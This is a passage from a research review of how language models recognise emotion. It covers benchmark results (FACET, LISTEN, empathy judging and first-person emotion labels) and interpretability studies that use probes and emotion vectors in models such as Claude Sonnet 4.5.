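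| Kimi K2 | 47.5% | 23.3% | 51.7% | 46.9% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 25.8% | 48.9% | 44.0% | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 47.5% | 24.7% | 45.6% | 43.7% | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 43.3% | 24.2% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 891 |

The most striking result is the drop in scores from apparent to hidden emotion. GPT-5 scored 60.28% on apparent emotion and 31.94% on hidden emotion, and no model got more than 38.33% of the hidden items right in English. In one hidden item, Mary finds out that her husband is secretly deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He claims he was only clearing his phone's memory. Mary replies that he and his ex seem to be chatting very happily, and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. Although this is literally an offer, the keyed answer is that she feels dissatisfaction or anger.

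Few readers would take Mary's offer at face value, but a system that responds only to surface cues might, since "happily" is the only emotion word in her reply. Lv and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer meaning beyond the literal words. Something like this is probably true, since all nine models did worse on hidden items than on apparent ones in both languages.

However, GPT-5's score fell much less in Chinese, from 66.94% to 57.60%. If it simply struggled to infer unstated feelings, it should have had similar trouble with the same scenes in Chinese. Lv and colleagues chose the 62 emotion labels partly for their relevance to emotional expression in Chinese, and distinctions that are clear in one language can blur in another. The English list includes dissatisfaction, anger, resentment, annoyance, aversion, grievance and jealousy, and a thoughtful reader could defend several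 of these as labels for Mary's feelings.

The errors that Lv and colleagues describe fit this explanation. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. The models read the feeling beneath the polite question as hurt, while the experts read it as resistance. That mistake could matter in a conversation, but the models did recognize that the question expressed a negative feeling.

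Scores varied more on the crisis items than on anything else in the keyed part. Each item describes a person at risk, and the model has to choose one of five levels of severity, so guessing would score 20%. In English, scores ranged from 41.67% (Qwen3) to 72.22% (Gemini), and in Chinese from 33.89% (GLM-4.5) to 77.22% (Gemini). Most models erred towards caution. Several gave a high risk rating to someone who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, apparently because of isolated negative phrases, as a keyword detector might. The scoring doesn't distinguish between overestimating and underestimating a risk, although underestimating it is usually far more dangerous.

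### Why the two tests disagree

The difference in scores comes mostly from the tests. GPT-5 is much newer than ChatGPT-4 and is unlikely to have a third less emotional intelligence.

The number of possible answers greatly affects how hard a question is. Alfonso's question has five options, and only one of the others is close to relief. In FACET's format, the model would have to pick "relief" from a list that also includes happiness, contentment, gratification, relaxation, calmness and hope. A random guess would be right once in 62 attempts instead of once in five. On items with a single correct emotion, a wrong answer gets the same score however close it is. Between a fifth and a third of the items in the three emotion sets have more than one correct label.

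FACET's makers also wanted hard questions, so they kept items that contained some misleading information. The tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, by contrast, have to be answerable by ordinary people. FACET's published results cover only models, so we can't compare them with people's scores on the same items to judge whether 54% is poor or excellent. On the older tests, where most questions have four or five options, people scored only 56%.

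The two results are therefore compatible. Models are good at picking the emotion that fits a situation from a short list, but much worse at naming the exact shade of emotion an expert had in mind. The second result may reflect the answer key as much as the models, because scoring against the key assumes that there is one exact shade.

FACET has an advantage on contamination because its items are recent, but they may favor a model that helped write them. OpenAI's o3 drafted a pilot set, which psychologists rewrote. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the nine models tested, then generated more than 800 candidate items from those examples, and the psychologists filtered and revised them. A model might do better on questions in its own style, but Claude came third in English, so any benefit was not large.

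Qwen3 came last on both parts of the English test, the keyed answers and the dialogue ratings. Among the other eight models, the ranking by dialogue is almost the reverse of the ranking by keyed answers. GPT-5 won only 1.4% of its English dialogue match-ups with Kimi K2, excluding draws. Lv and colleagues take this as evidence that perceiving emotion and responding to it are separate abilities in language models.

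That may be right, but the ratings also reflect criteria that favour short, informal replies and open-ended questions. Psychologists wrote the criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the models being rated, applied them. A reply of more than about 300 English words had to be clearly better than its rival just to draw. GPT-5 scored 1474 for helping users regulate their emotions, second only to Kimi, but its scores for matching the user's tone (653) and sounding natural (604) pulled its average down. This pattern suggests that GPT-5 gives sensible help in the form of a formulaic list, more than that it can't use what it perceives. Gemini rated its own replies seventh out of nine in English, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them.

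### Experts, bystanders and the person who got the reply

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models are fit to judge empathy. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on February 11, 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026). Three communication experts, a larger group of lay raters, and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to be supportive. They rated the conversations on 21 questions, such as how much the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice.

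Kumar and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed, without treating any rating as the truth. They used weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Kappa was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the lay raters and the experts.

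Gemini's figure has a slight advantage because the researchers compared the model with the median of the three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. The lay raters had the same advantage but still did much worse. They also gave higher marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", the experts considered the remark dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everyone's, while one lay rater thought it validated the person's emotions.

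The experts agreed most on things that can more or less be counted, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or asked questions (0.76 in one set of conversations). In that same set, their agreement was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experience. This makes it hard to settle by expert vote whether a chatbot's reply shows understanding, since trained people often disagree about the same few lines.

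Gemini was weak at judging whether a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its agreement with the experts was only 0.17, hardly better than the lay raters', while the experts' median agreement was 0.49. This is a serious gap in a judge, because dismissive replies are the ones a developer would most want to catch.

One comparison weakens the case for using experts' ratings as the answer key. For one of the four sets of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support and received the replies. On the six questions where they could make the comparison, the lay raters agreed with those people at 0.33 and the experts, despite their better training, at only 0.11.

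Kumar and colleagues reasonably warn against concluding that the lay raters understood better. People who receive support may be polite about it, and lay raters are often generous, so both groups may give high marks for unrelated reasons. Still, a model trained or selected to agree with experts will produce replies that experts consider empathic, and an agreement of 0.11 is little reason to expect that the recipients will feel the same.

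### The writer's own answer

The same doubt applies to tests of emotion recognition, most of which take their labels from observers. To test how good such labels are, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 Americans to submit posts from their own social media accounts and mark every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". This produced 729 posts, with the writers' own labels as the answer key. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

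| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of a rater's labels that the writer had also chosen, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the rater found. F1 combines the two, and a perfect rater would score 1. All the scores here are low. For both human and model raters, more than half the emotions they attributed to a writer were ones the writer had not chosen.

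The models' lead came almost entirely from recall. They found half of the writers' emotions, whereas people found 25% to 30%, but a given label from a model was no more likely to be right than one from a person. The way labels were combined may explain some of the lead. Li and colleagues used a majority vote in at least part of their analysis, which removes any emotion that most raters did not choose. The models agreed with one another more than people did, so more of their labels would survive the vote. This agreement does not show that the labels were accurate, because five models that have learned the same conventions about how sad people sound will agree about a post whether or not its writer was sad.

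The raters who resembled the writer did as well as the models or better on a few emotions (grief, sadness and curiosity). Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their labels only marginally.

Even the writer's own label is an imperfect answer key. Li and colleagues asked writers what emotions their posts expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt, and some of the posts were nearly a year old. Still, if onlookers' labels match the writers' this poorly, a model that scores perfectly on onlookers' labels may often be wrong about the writers.

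Other research with first-person material has had mixed results. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students did, even though some of the students had watched the original videos and could also use faces and voices. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that models have difficulty matching the specific emotion words people use about themselves. The models sometimes produced terms that agreed with theories of emotion but missed cues in the context.

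These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. A long autobiographical story contains much more evidence than a short post. Judging how good or bad somebody feels is also easier than choosing the word they would use for the feeling. The comparison with people matters too. On the posts that Li and colleagues collected, the models read the writers' emotions poorly, but better than the human onlookers did.

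### When the words and the voice disagree

Speech allows the words to stay the same while the feeling changes. Someone can say "It's eleven o'clock" in a bored, frightened or furious voice, but the transcript is identical each time, so a system that relies on vocabulary can't tell the three apart.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LISTEN, built from recordings of this kind. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions are drawn from existing collections of emotional speech. In one part, actors read neutral sentences in different emotional tones, and the correct answer is the emotion the actor was portraying. In other parts, the words and tone either match or conflict, as in sarcasm. The final part has only wordless sounds, such as laughs and sighs.

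The models did poorly in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion in 34.9% of the neutral sentences from the audio alone, and in 41.7% when it also had the transcript. Uniform guessing would get 12.5%, so it did detect some emotion in the audio. But it chose "neutral" far too often, as if it were relying on the wording. Adding the transcript lowered the accuracy of a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the transcript contained no information about the emotion.

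On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, the best models scored 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always choosing the most common answer. On the sarcastic clips, the best result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42.6%, only slightly above the 39.0% that the same strategy would have scored. When given the audio, models labeled most of the sarcastic clips as ridicule or frustration, whatever the speaker's actual emotion was. They had apparently detected that the voice contradicted the words and responded with a stock category for sarcasm, as a learned template would.

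Specialised speech systems have a related problem when a speaker's tone conflicts with the words. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that accuracy fell across eight established approaches on such recordings. One example it describes is a soldier's last message to his parents before a suicide mission, in which he speaks loving words in a voice trembling with terror.

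The most recent results are in Jing and Laban's *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 in June 2026. The text tests described above stop at models from 2025, so their absolute scores probably understate what current models can do. GPT-audio-1.5 reached an accuracy of up to 90.7% on one collection of acted speech, whereas no model in LISTEN got above 43.1% on any part that involved audio. But the actors' sentences were written to express the emotion, so a model could get much of the answer from a transcript alone.

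Jing and Laban tested what happens when a speaker's words and voice convey different emotions. They scored the words and the voice of each recording for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, and measured conflict as the distance between the two sets of scores. This measure correlated at 0.65 with human listeners' judgements of mismatch. Whenever the model was given the audio, greater conflict raised the odds of an error in acted sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and unscripted online monologues. This held after they controlled for the emotion involved.

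Conventional classifiers trained on the same three-scale measurements did not have this problem, and if anything, conflict helped them. The recordings therefore contained the information needed to resolve the conflict, but the language models used it badly. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the task and the language models had only a prompt. A language model with similar training might learn to give the soldier's voice more weight than his words.

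## Reading emotion from a model's internal activity

In the speech tests, simple classifiers made good use of emotional information that the language models handled badly. Similarly, a language model's activations may contain more information about the writer's feelings than its answers show. Or they may contain nothing that corresponds to an emotion, even when the answers are good. Test scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have begun to examine the activations, mostly with probes and emotion vectors.

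### How probes and emotion vectors work

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) used about 400,000 short Reddit-style posts to train their probe, each categorized as "neutral" or as one of six emotions. They ran each post through a language model without changing the model's weights, recorded the last token's activations at one layer, and trained the probe to predict the post's category from those activations. They then tested the probe on posts they had not used for training.

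The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For activations h, weights w and a constant b, the probability that a text is sad is 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h is the sum of the products. Training changes only w and b. If this formula works on new texts, the information must already be in the activations in an accessible form. Zhang and Zhong's probe had two layers of its own, so it could do slightly more of the computation itself.

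In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the probe was right 14% of the time at the input, which is chance for seven categories. Its accuracy rose to 64% a quarter of the way through the network and 80% at three quarters, then slipped to 79% at the final layer. It starts at chance because, before the first layer, the activations at the last token reflect only that token, which is usually part of the chat formatting rather than the post. The rise shows that the network gathers emotional information from the post, but that information could come from words like "furious" as easily as from the situation described.

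To compute an emotion vector, researchers average a model's activations over many texts about one emotion, then subtract the average across all the emotions they are studying. This doesn't require training a classifier.

| | Average activations | Minus the overall average, (9, 1, 2) | With the first number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | (10, 4, 1) | (1, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −1) |
| Fear | (9, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
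| Joy | (8, −2, 1) | (−1, −3, −1) | (0, −3, −1) |

The subtraction matters because activations for any two texts have a lot in common. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The raw averages for grief and joy have a similarity of 0.81, mostly because the first number is large in both. Subtraction lowers the similarity to −0.82.

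To score a new message for grief, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the grief vector, add up the products and divide by the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squares). Suppose the first activation grows with the length of a message. A long question about train times, with activations (15, 1, 2), would score 4.8 for grief on the vector in the third column. Researchers can find such patterns in neutral texts and remove them, as in the last column, which lowers the score to 0.3. If the message about the two plates had activations (12, 3, 1), it would score 2.5 for grief, 1.0 for fear and −3.2 for joy.

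This correction makes a big difference in real networks. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. Removing the neutral patterns raised the average AUROC for recognising an emotion from about 0.61 to between 0.88 and 0.89. At the layers chosen for study, a single pattern accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts, making it even more dominant than the first number in the example.

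The most extensive work with emotion vectors comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics and told it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. They then averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear, and mostly worked with a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

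Claude's stories rely on stock gestures. In two of the five published examples for "nervous", someone wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and in two of the five for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack. A vector derived from such stories could partly represent these stock descriptions rather than the emotion, so the case for the vectors depends on their results on other kinds of text.

### Stories without emotion words

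Keeman tested whether probes still work when the text doesn't name an emotion. The study used 96 vignettes without emotion words, covering eight emotions, with three topics for each emotion and four stories for each combination, plus 96 neutral texts on the same topics. One vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photograph beside a small urn. For comparison, Keeman took 80 descriptions with explicit emotion words from a crowdsourced collection. The study tested three small open models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base and an assistant version.

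Linear probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly in all six models, with AUROCs of 0.999 to 1.000. They reached that level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Identifying which of the eight emotions a story conveyed was harder, and removing the emotion words lowered performance by 1.1% to 6.6%.

| Model | Emotion words present | No emotion words | Trained with the words, tested without | Trained without the words, tested with |
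|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, assistant | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Keeman concludes that the models do two separate things: they detect that a text is emotionally significant without relying on emotion words, and they identify which emotion it conveys by relying partly on those words.

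The paper gives chance for the eight-way task as 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy. Its scores are AUROCs, for which chance is 0.5 regardless of the number of categories, but they are still far above that. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors are a more demanding baseline. They reached 0.84 to 0.88 on a different set of stories, but nobody has reported how they perform on Keeman's vignettes. If they scored similarly there, 0.93 would be a modest improvement over using word choice alone, and 0.99 a substantial one.

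The near-perfect separation of emotional from neutral texts is harder to interpret. The control with vivid but neutral passages, such as the one on watchmaking, shows that the probe wasn't just detecting rich description. In the smallest assistant model, Keeman found that the average probability the probe gave these passages of being emotional fell from 0.32 at the first point measured to 0.04 by the tenth of sixteen layers. So the network's processing does remove some misleading resemblance between vivid and emotional language. But a probe that had learned the vocabulary of bad events would also class the watchmaking passage as neutral, because such a passage is unlikely to contain words like "urn". An easily detected difference between the two kinds of text would also explain the perfect scores in the earliest layers.

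The last two columns of the table provide better evidence. Probes trained on the texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the stories without them. A probe that had learned only to recognise words like "devastated" could not have done this. The activations for grief that somebody names and grief that a reader has to infer must therefore overlap considerably. Some of this overlap may come from events that both sets describe, since people who name their grief also tend to mention the death that caused it.

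Transfer worked better in the other direction in every model, which Keeman takes to mean that the keyword-free stories produce a purer emotional signal. But texts with emotion words are easier for any probe, so a fairer measure is how many points a probe loses compared with one trained on the same kind of text it is tested on. In Gemma's base model, that loss is 4.2 points on texts with emotion words and 4.6 on texts without. The gap between the two losses is 0.4 to 2.2 points in the four larger models and about 5 to 6 points in the two smallest, so the claim of a purer signal has little support outside the smallest two.

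Keeman also examined how the activations cluster without a probe. In four of the six models, they clustered more by which set a text came from than by its emotion. This suggests that the presence of emotion words affects the activations more than the emotion does, though the clusters were faint in every case. A clinician wrote one set and crowdworkers wrote the other, so some of the clustering may reflect differences in prose style.

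One person wrote all the vignettes, and no independent panel checked that readers would see the intended emotions in them. There were also only four for each combination of emotion and topic. Keeman tested whether vignettes about one emotion resemble each other across topics more than they resemble those about other emotions, and none of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. With so few vignettes, the tests had only about a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed. Keeman built the larger AIPsy-Affect battery partly to fix this.

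### A changed dose, a denial and two people

Anthropic's researchers came closer to the strictest kind of test, which changes the emotional meaning of a prompt while barely changing its words. In one set of prompts, a user reports taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that as the dose rises to a life-threatening level, activation along the "afraid" vector increases and activation along the "calm" vector falls.

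Sofroniew and colleagues traced a second version layer by layer. In it, the user feels great and is no longer in pain after taking either 1000 mg or 8000 mg, and wants help getting more. The early layers show no clear difference in emotion at the digit that differs, which makes sense because "1" and "8" aren't emotional in themselves. In later layers, the "terrified" vector becomes much more active for the higher dose. The difference is greatest at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

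A detector of alarming words would treat the two messages alike. The network has combined the number with the drug, which is good evidence that it is sensitive to the situation. The "terrified" vector reflects how dangerous the situation is, or how a concerned listener might react to it. This user is cheerful, so the vector isn't evidence that the network has identified the user's feelings. Anyone who used it to monitor what users feel would wrongly conclude that this person is terrified.

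Context can also change the activations for identical words. In another pair of prompts, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then gives the same description of a big anniversary party. A keyword detector would find the same festive words in both messages. The model's early layers also process the party description almost identically. In the late layers, the "happy" vector is slightly more active in the good version throughout the description and much more active just before the reply.

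The negation experiments compare statements that someone is feeling a certain emotion with statements that they are not. At the emotion word, the early layers respond similarly to both. By the late layers, activation for the emotion remains strong if it was affirmed but has dropped nearly to zero if it was denied. ELIZA's rule for sadness has no equivalent of this later adjustment for negation.

Each of the sixteen short texts in the last set describes two people who feel different emotions, then mentions both people again. When the text returns to the person mentioned first, even with just a pronoun, that person's emotion becomes active again in the later layers while the other person's stays low. The network has therefore linked each emotion to the person who feels it, which a method that ignores word order couldn't do. But these texts name both emotions. A sentence like "Ana got the job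 that Ben wanted" would be a harder test because the network would have to infer the two feelings before assigning them.

### Valence, arousal and finer distinctions

Among the 171 vectors, those for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, as do those for sadness and grief, while those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. Sofroniew and colleagues analyzed the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones.

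These two directions resemble valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), which many psychologists regard as the main dimensions of human emotion. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first direction correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

Sofroniew and colleagues say this resemblance is unsurprising, and that a simple method for turning text into vectors would probably produce a similar structure, perhaps even from the emotion words alone. People write about grief and sadness in similar contexts, so any system that records how words occur together will place them close to each other. The structure shows that the vectors capture meaningful relations between emotions, but it doesn't show that the network can recognise grief in a particular situation.

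Work on open models suggests that the distinction between positive and negative is much stronger than finer emotional distinctions. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) ran 36,308 Reddit comments through seven models and used an algorithm to group the activations without emotion labels. In every model, the clearest division was into two groups. With positive and negative comments weighted equally, 78% to 84% fell into the group that matched their label.

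The finer distinctions were weaker but still present. Linear probes recovered a good deal of information about the 28 specific labels, and comments with different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a group about twice as often as those from different families. A probe can detect a difference that accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, whereas grouping mainly reflects the largest differences. Both results are consistent with the errors on FACET, where models chose a neighbouring negative emotion more readily than a positive one. A network that separates hurt from resentment only weakly may still have enough information to tell them apart, if later processing uses it.

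The structure also carries over, at least roughly, between kinds of writing and between languages. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found emotional directions in several open models using artificial sentences, then looked for them in eight collections of human writing, including tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories. The average direction for an emotion in the human texts had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 with the direction from the artificial sentences. But the probes they trained to identify the emotion of individual texts from those directions had an average accuracy of only 39% to 47%, so a direction can be very stable when averaged over thousands of texts and still be a poor guide to the emotion in a single one.

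### Whose emotion the activations represent

A conversation with a grieving person has at least two emotional tones, the person's grief and the warmth of a suitable reply. If the "sad" vector is active, it isn't obvious which tone it reflects. Most prompts are no help in telling them apart because the two tones are often similar.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for which a good reply should have a different tone from the message. In one, the user complains that the last answer was useless. In another, the user has put an entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency on a colleague's advice. The researchers compared the emotion vectors' activation at the end of the user's statement with that at the colon before the reply. The two correlated at only 0.11, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Because the researchers chose prompts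 with a mismatch, this result shows that the two tones can differ but doesn't show that they usually do.

The values at the colon also better predict the reply that follows. Across a twenty-token reply, the vectors' average activation correlated at 0.87 with their activation at the colon and at 0.59 with their activation at the end of the user's statement. The activations therefore already contain much of the reply's emotional tone before the model produces its first word.

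The "loving" vector looks rather like a learned template. It became much more active at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed, and it was also active in all of a separate set of twelve prompts, which ranged from a break-in to a baby's first steps. The assistant's activations seem to include a disposition towards warmth that doesn't depend on the situation. But the other vectors changed with the message, as they did with the dose of Tylenol, so this disposition can't explain the whole pattern.

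Researchers also wanted to know whether the network represents a user's emotions separately from the assistant's. They had a model write dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, for example an excited person and a melancholy assistant. They then computed four vectors for each emotion from these dialogues.

| | During the person's turns | During the assistant's turns |
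|---|---|---|
| The person's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two "present speaker" vectors for an emotion were very similar, as were the two "other speaker" vectors, but a "present speaker" vector and an "other speaker" vector for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The network therefore uses one direction for sadness in whoever is speaking and another for sadness in whoever is listening, so the direction that represents a given person's sadness changes when the turn passes. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the person and the assistant with two people with generic names.

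For a reply to the message about the plates, this would mean that the activations can represent the writer's grief and the reply's warmth separately and at the same time. Cognitive empathy requires something like this, since a helper has to keep track of another person's despair without writing despairingly. The "other speaker" vectors also seem to contain some information about how the present speaker might react, so they may not represent only the other person's feelings.

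The finding also makes the vectors less like human emotions. People feel their own emotions first-hand and infer those of others, whereas Claude's vectors apparently apply in the same way to the assistant, the user and a character in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out, though, that the assistant has a special representation their methods missed.

### Whether the emotion lasts through a conversation

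The emotion vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the one about to come, so when Claude writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions. Human sadness lasts longer than this, since a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The difference raises the question of whether Claude still represents a user's grief after the conversation turns to another subject, such as recipes.

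Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion, one that a probe could identify at any point in a dialogue, even when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. They generated dialogues in which an introduction assigned a character one of fifteen emotions, then trained the probe on the character's turns in five kinds of scene.

| Scene | Probe accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
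|---|---|
| Character expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Character hides it | 76.0% |
| Character discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Character writes a story | 76.0% |
| Character discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe did far better than chance in these tests, even when the character didn't show the emotion. But when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little recognisable emotional content, and even those activated it only weakly. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues instead of a general representation of what a character feels.

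Even without a lasting signal, the network can recover the emotion from the earlier text. Language models do this with attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. For each token, a layer computes a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. It also computes a query for the current token, compares it with every earlier key, and takes a weighted average of the values. A value's weight grows exponentially with its match score, so if "funeral" scores 3 points higher than another word, it gets e³, or about 20, times the weight.

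Suppose the person with the two plates has moved on to cooking and asks how much pasta to make. The query might match the keys for "two plates" and "funeral", and attention would then retrieve information about the loss. The network would not have to keep representing grief throughout the conversation about cooking. Sofroniew and colleagues think this is one way a lasting emotional state could exist, although they haven't shown that the lookup happens. They suggest that the state could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

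*Emotion is not External Knowledge* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a model can keep using sparse emotional clues after a conversation has changed topic. Its method identifies a few attention heads, the components that each look up information from earlier words, and strengthens the influence of the words those heads already weight most heavily.

Zhang and Zhong's probing experiments seem at first to contradict the failed search. They had two small models reply to emotional messages, then trained a probe to identify the user's emotion from the activations at different points in the reply. They tracked the signal for up to 400 tokens, or several paragraphs. Anger and fear remained detectable longest. Joy, surprise and disgust faded much sooner, even though the activations for disgust otherwise closely resemble those for anger.

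But a probe can succeed at this even if the model has no lasting emotional state. Replies to angry users are full of explanations and soothing phrases, while replies to happy users soon turn to practical matters, so a probe could predict the user's emotion just from the words of the reply. The models rarely echoed anger (Qwen3-4B did so for only 18% of angry messages), so the probe wasn't just detecting the same emotion in the reply. It may still have detected the way an assistant talks to angry people.

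One could test this by placing the same reply after an angry message and after a joyful one. If a probe could still distinguish the two cases, the difference would have to come from the earlier text. The anniversary prompts did this on a small scale, because both described the party in the same words, and they showed a faint difference that grew at the point of replying. That fits recall on demand better than a constant emotional state. Zhang and Zhong also tested their probe only on posts from the collection it was trained on. Anthropic's probe for lasting emotion had passed that kind of test before it failed on ordinary documents.

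### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can find information about emotion in a model's internal activity that the model doesn't use to produce its reply, so a probe's success doesn't show that the reply depends on that information.

Comparing probes with models' own answers shows that models leave some emotional information unused. When Zhang and Zhong asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to name the emotion in a post, it was right 51% of the time, while a probe on its activations was right 72% of the time. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the gap was only two points, with the model at 79% and the probe at 81%. Part of the gap comes from training, because the probe had thousands of labelled examples from which to learn how the labels separate, say, anger from disgust. Those labels came from another Qwen model, not from people, so the probe was partly learning how that model labels emotions.

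Khan and colleagues found a clearer case in a simpler task, judging whether tweets were positive or negative. The smaller of their two Qwen models was right 85.9% of the time. A classifier trained on how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other did no better, but adding the tweet's scores on eight emotion vectors raised accuracy to 92.1%. The activations therefore contained useful information that the model didn't fully use in its answers. The emotion scores helped much less on shopping reviews, and in one of the four comparisons there, they made the classifier slightly worse.

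Probes can also fail to find information that a model uses. A linear probe misses anything the network represents nonlinearly, and a probe on one token misses what the network stored at an earlier token for attention to retrieve. Anthropic's failed search for a lasting emotional state is therefore weak evidence that Claude lacks one.

The correlation of 0.87 between the colon and the reply comes closer to showing that the model uses the activations, since it connects them to what the model writes next. But the user's message could cause both the emotion vectors' activation and the reply's tone, without the activation affecting the tone. To rule that out, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the message the same.

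## Whether the processing is emergent and distributed

Comparing models can show where the emotional information in their activations comes from. If the information is emergent in the modest sense, it should appear in networks trained only to predict text. If it is distributed, no single unit should hold it. In an early result, a network trained this way held the information in a single unit, so it was emergent but not distributed.

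In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one step at a time, to predict product reviews byte by byte (a byte is roughly a character). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recounts that a single unit came to track sentiment and had a causal effect on the network's output, although the network was trained only to predict text. The unit probably arose because it helped with prediction, since a reviewer who starts out angry usually goes on complaining. The sentiment representation was therefore emergent, but it was concentrated in one unit rather than distributed across many. It also distinguished only good from bad, which is too coarse to separate grief from irritation.

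### Emotion trees and model size

Some psychologists arrange emotions in a hierarchy, with broad ones such as joy branching into specific ones such as optimism. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' word predictions imply a similar hierarchy. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions of emotional situations, ended each with "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability a model gave each of 135 emotion words of coming next.

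For every pair of emotion words, the researchers multiplied the two words' probabilities after each description and added up the products. If Y_na is the probability of word a after description n, the total for words a and b is C_ab = Σ_n Y_na·Y_nb. This total is large when both words tend to be likely after the same descriptions. An invented example with two descriptions shows how these totals produce a hierarchy.

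| | Optimism | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to hear back after a good interview | 0.4 | 0.5 |
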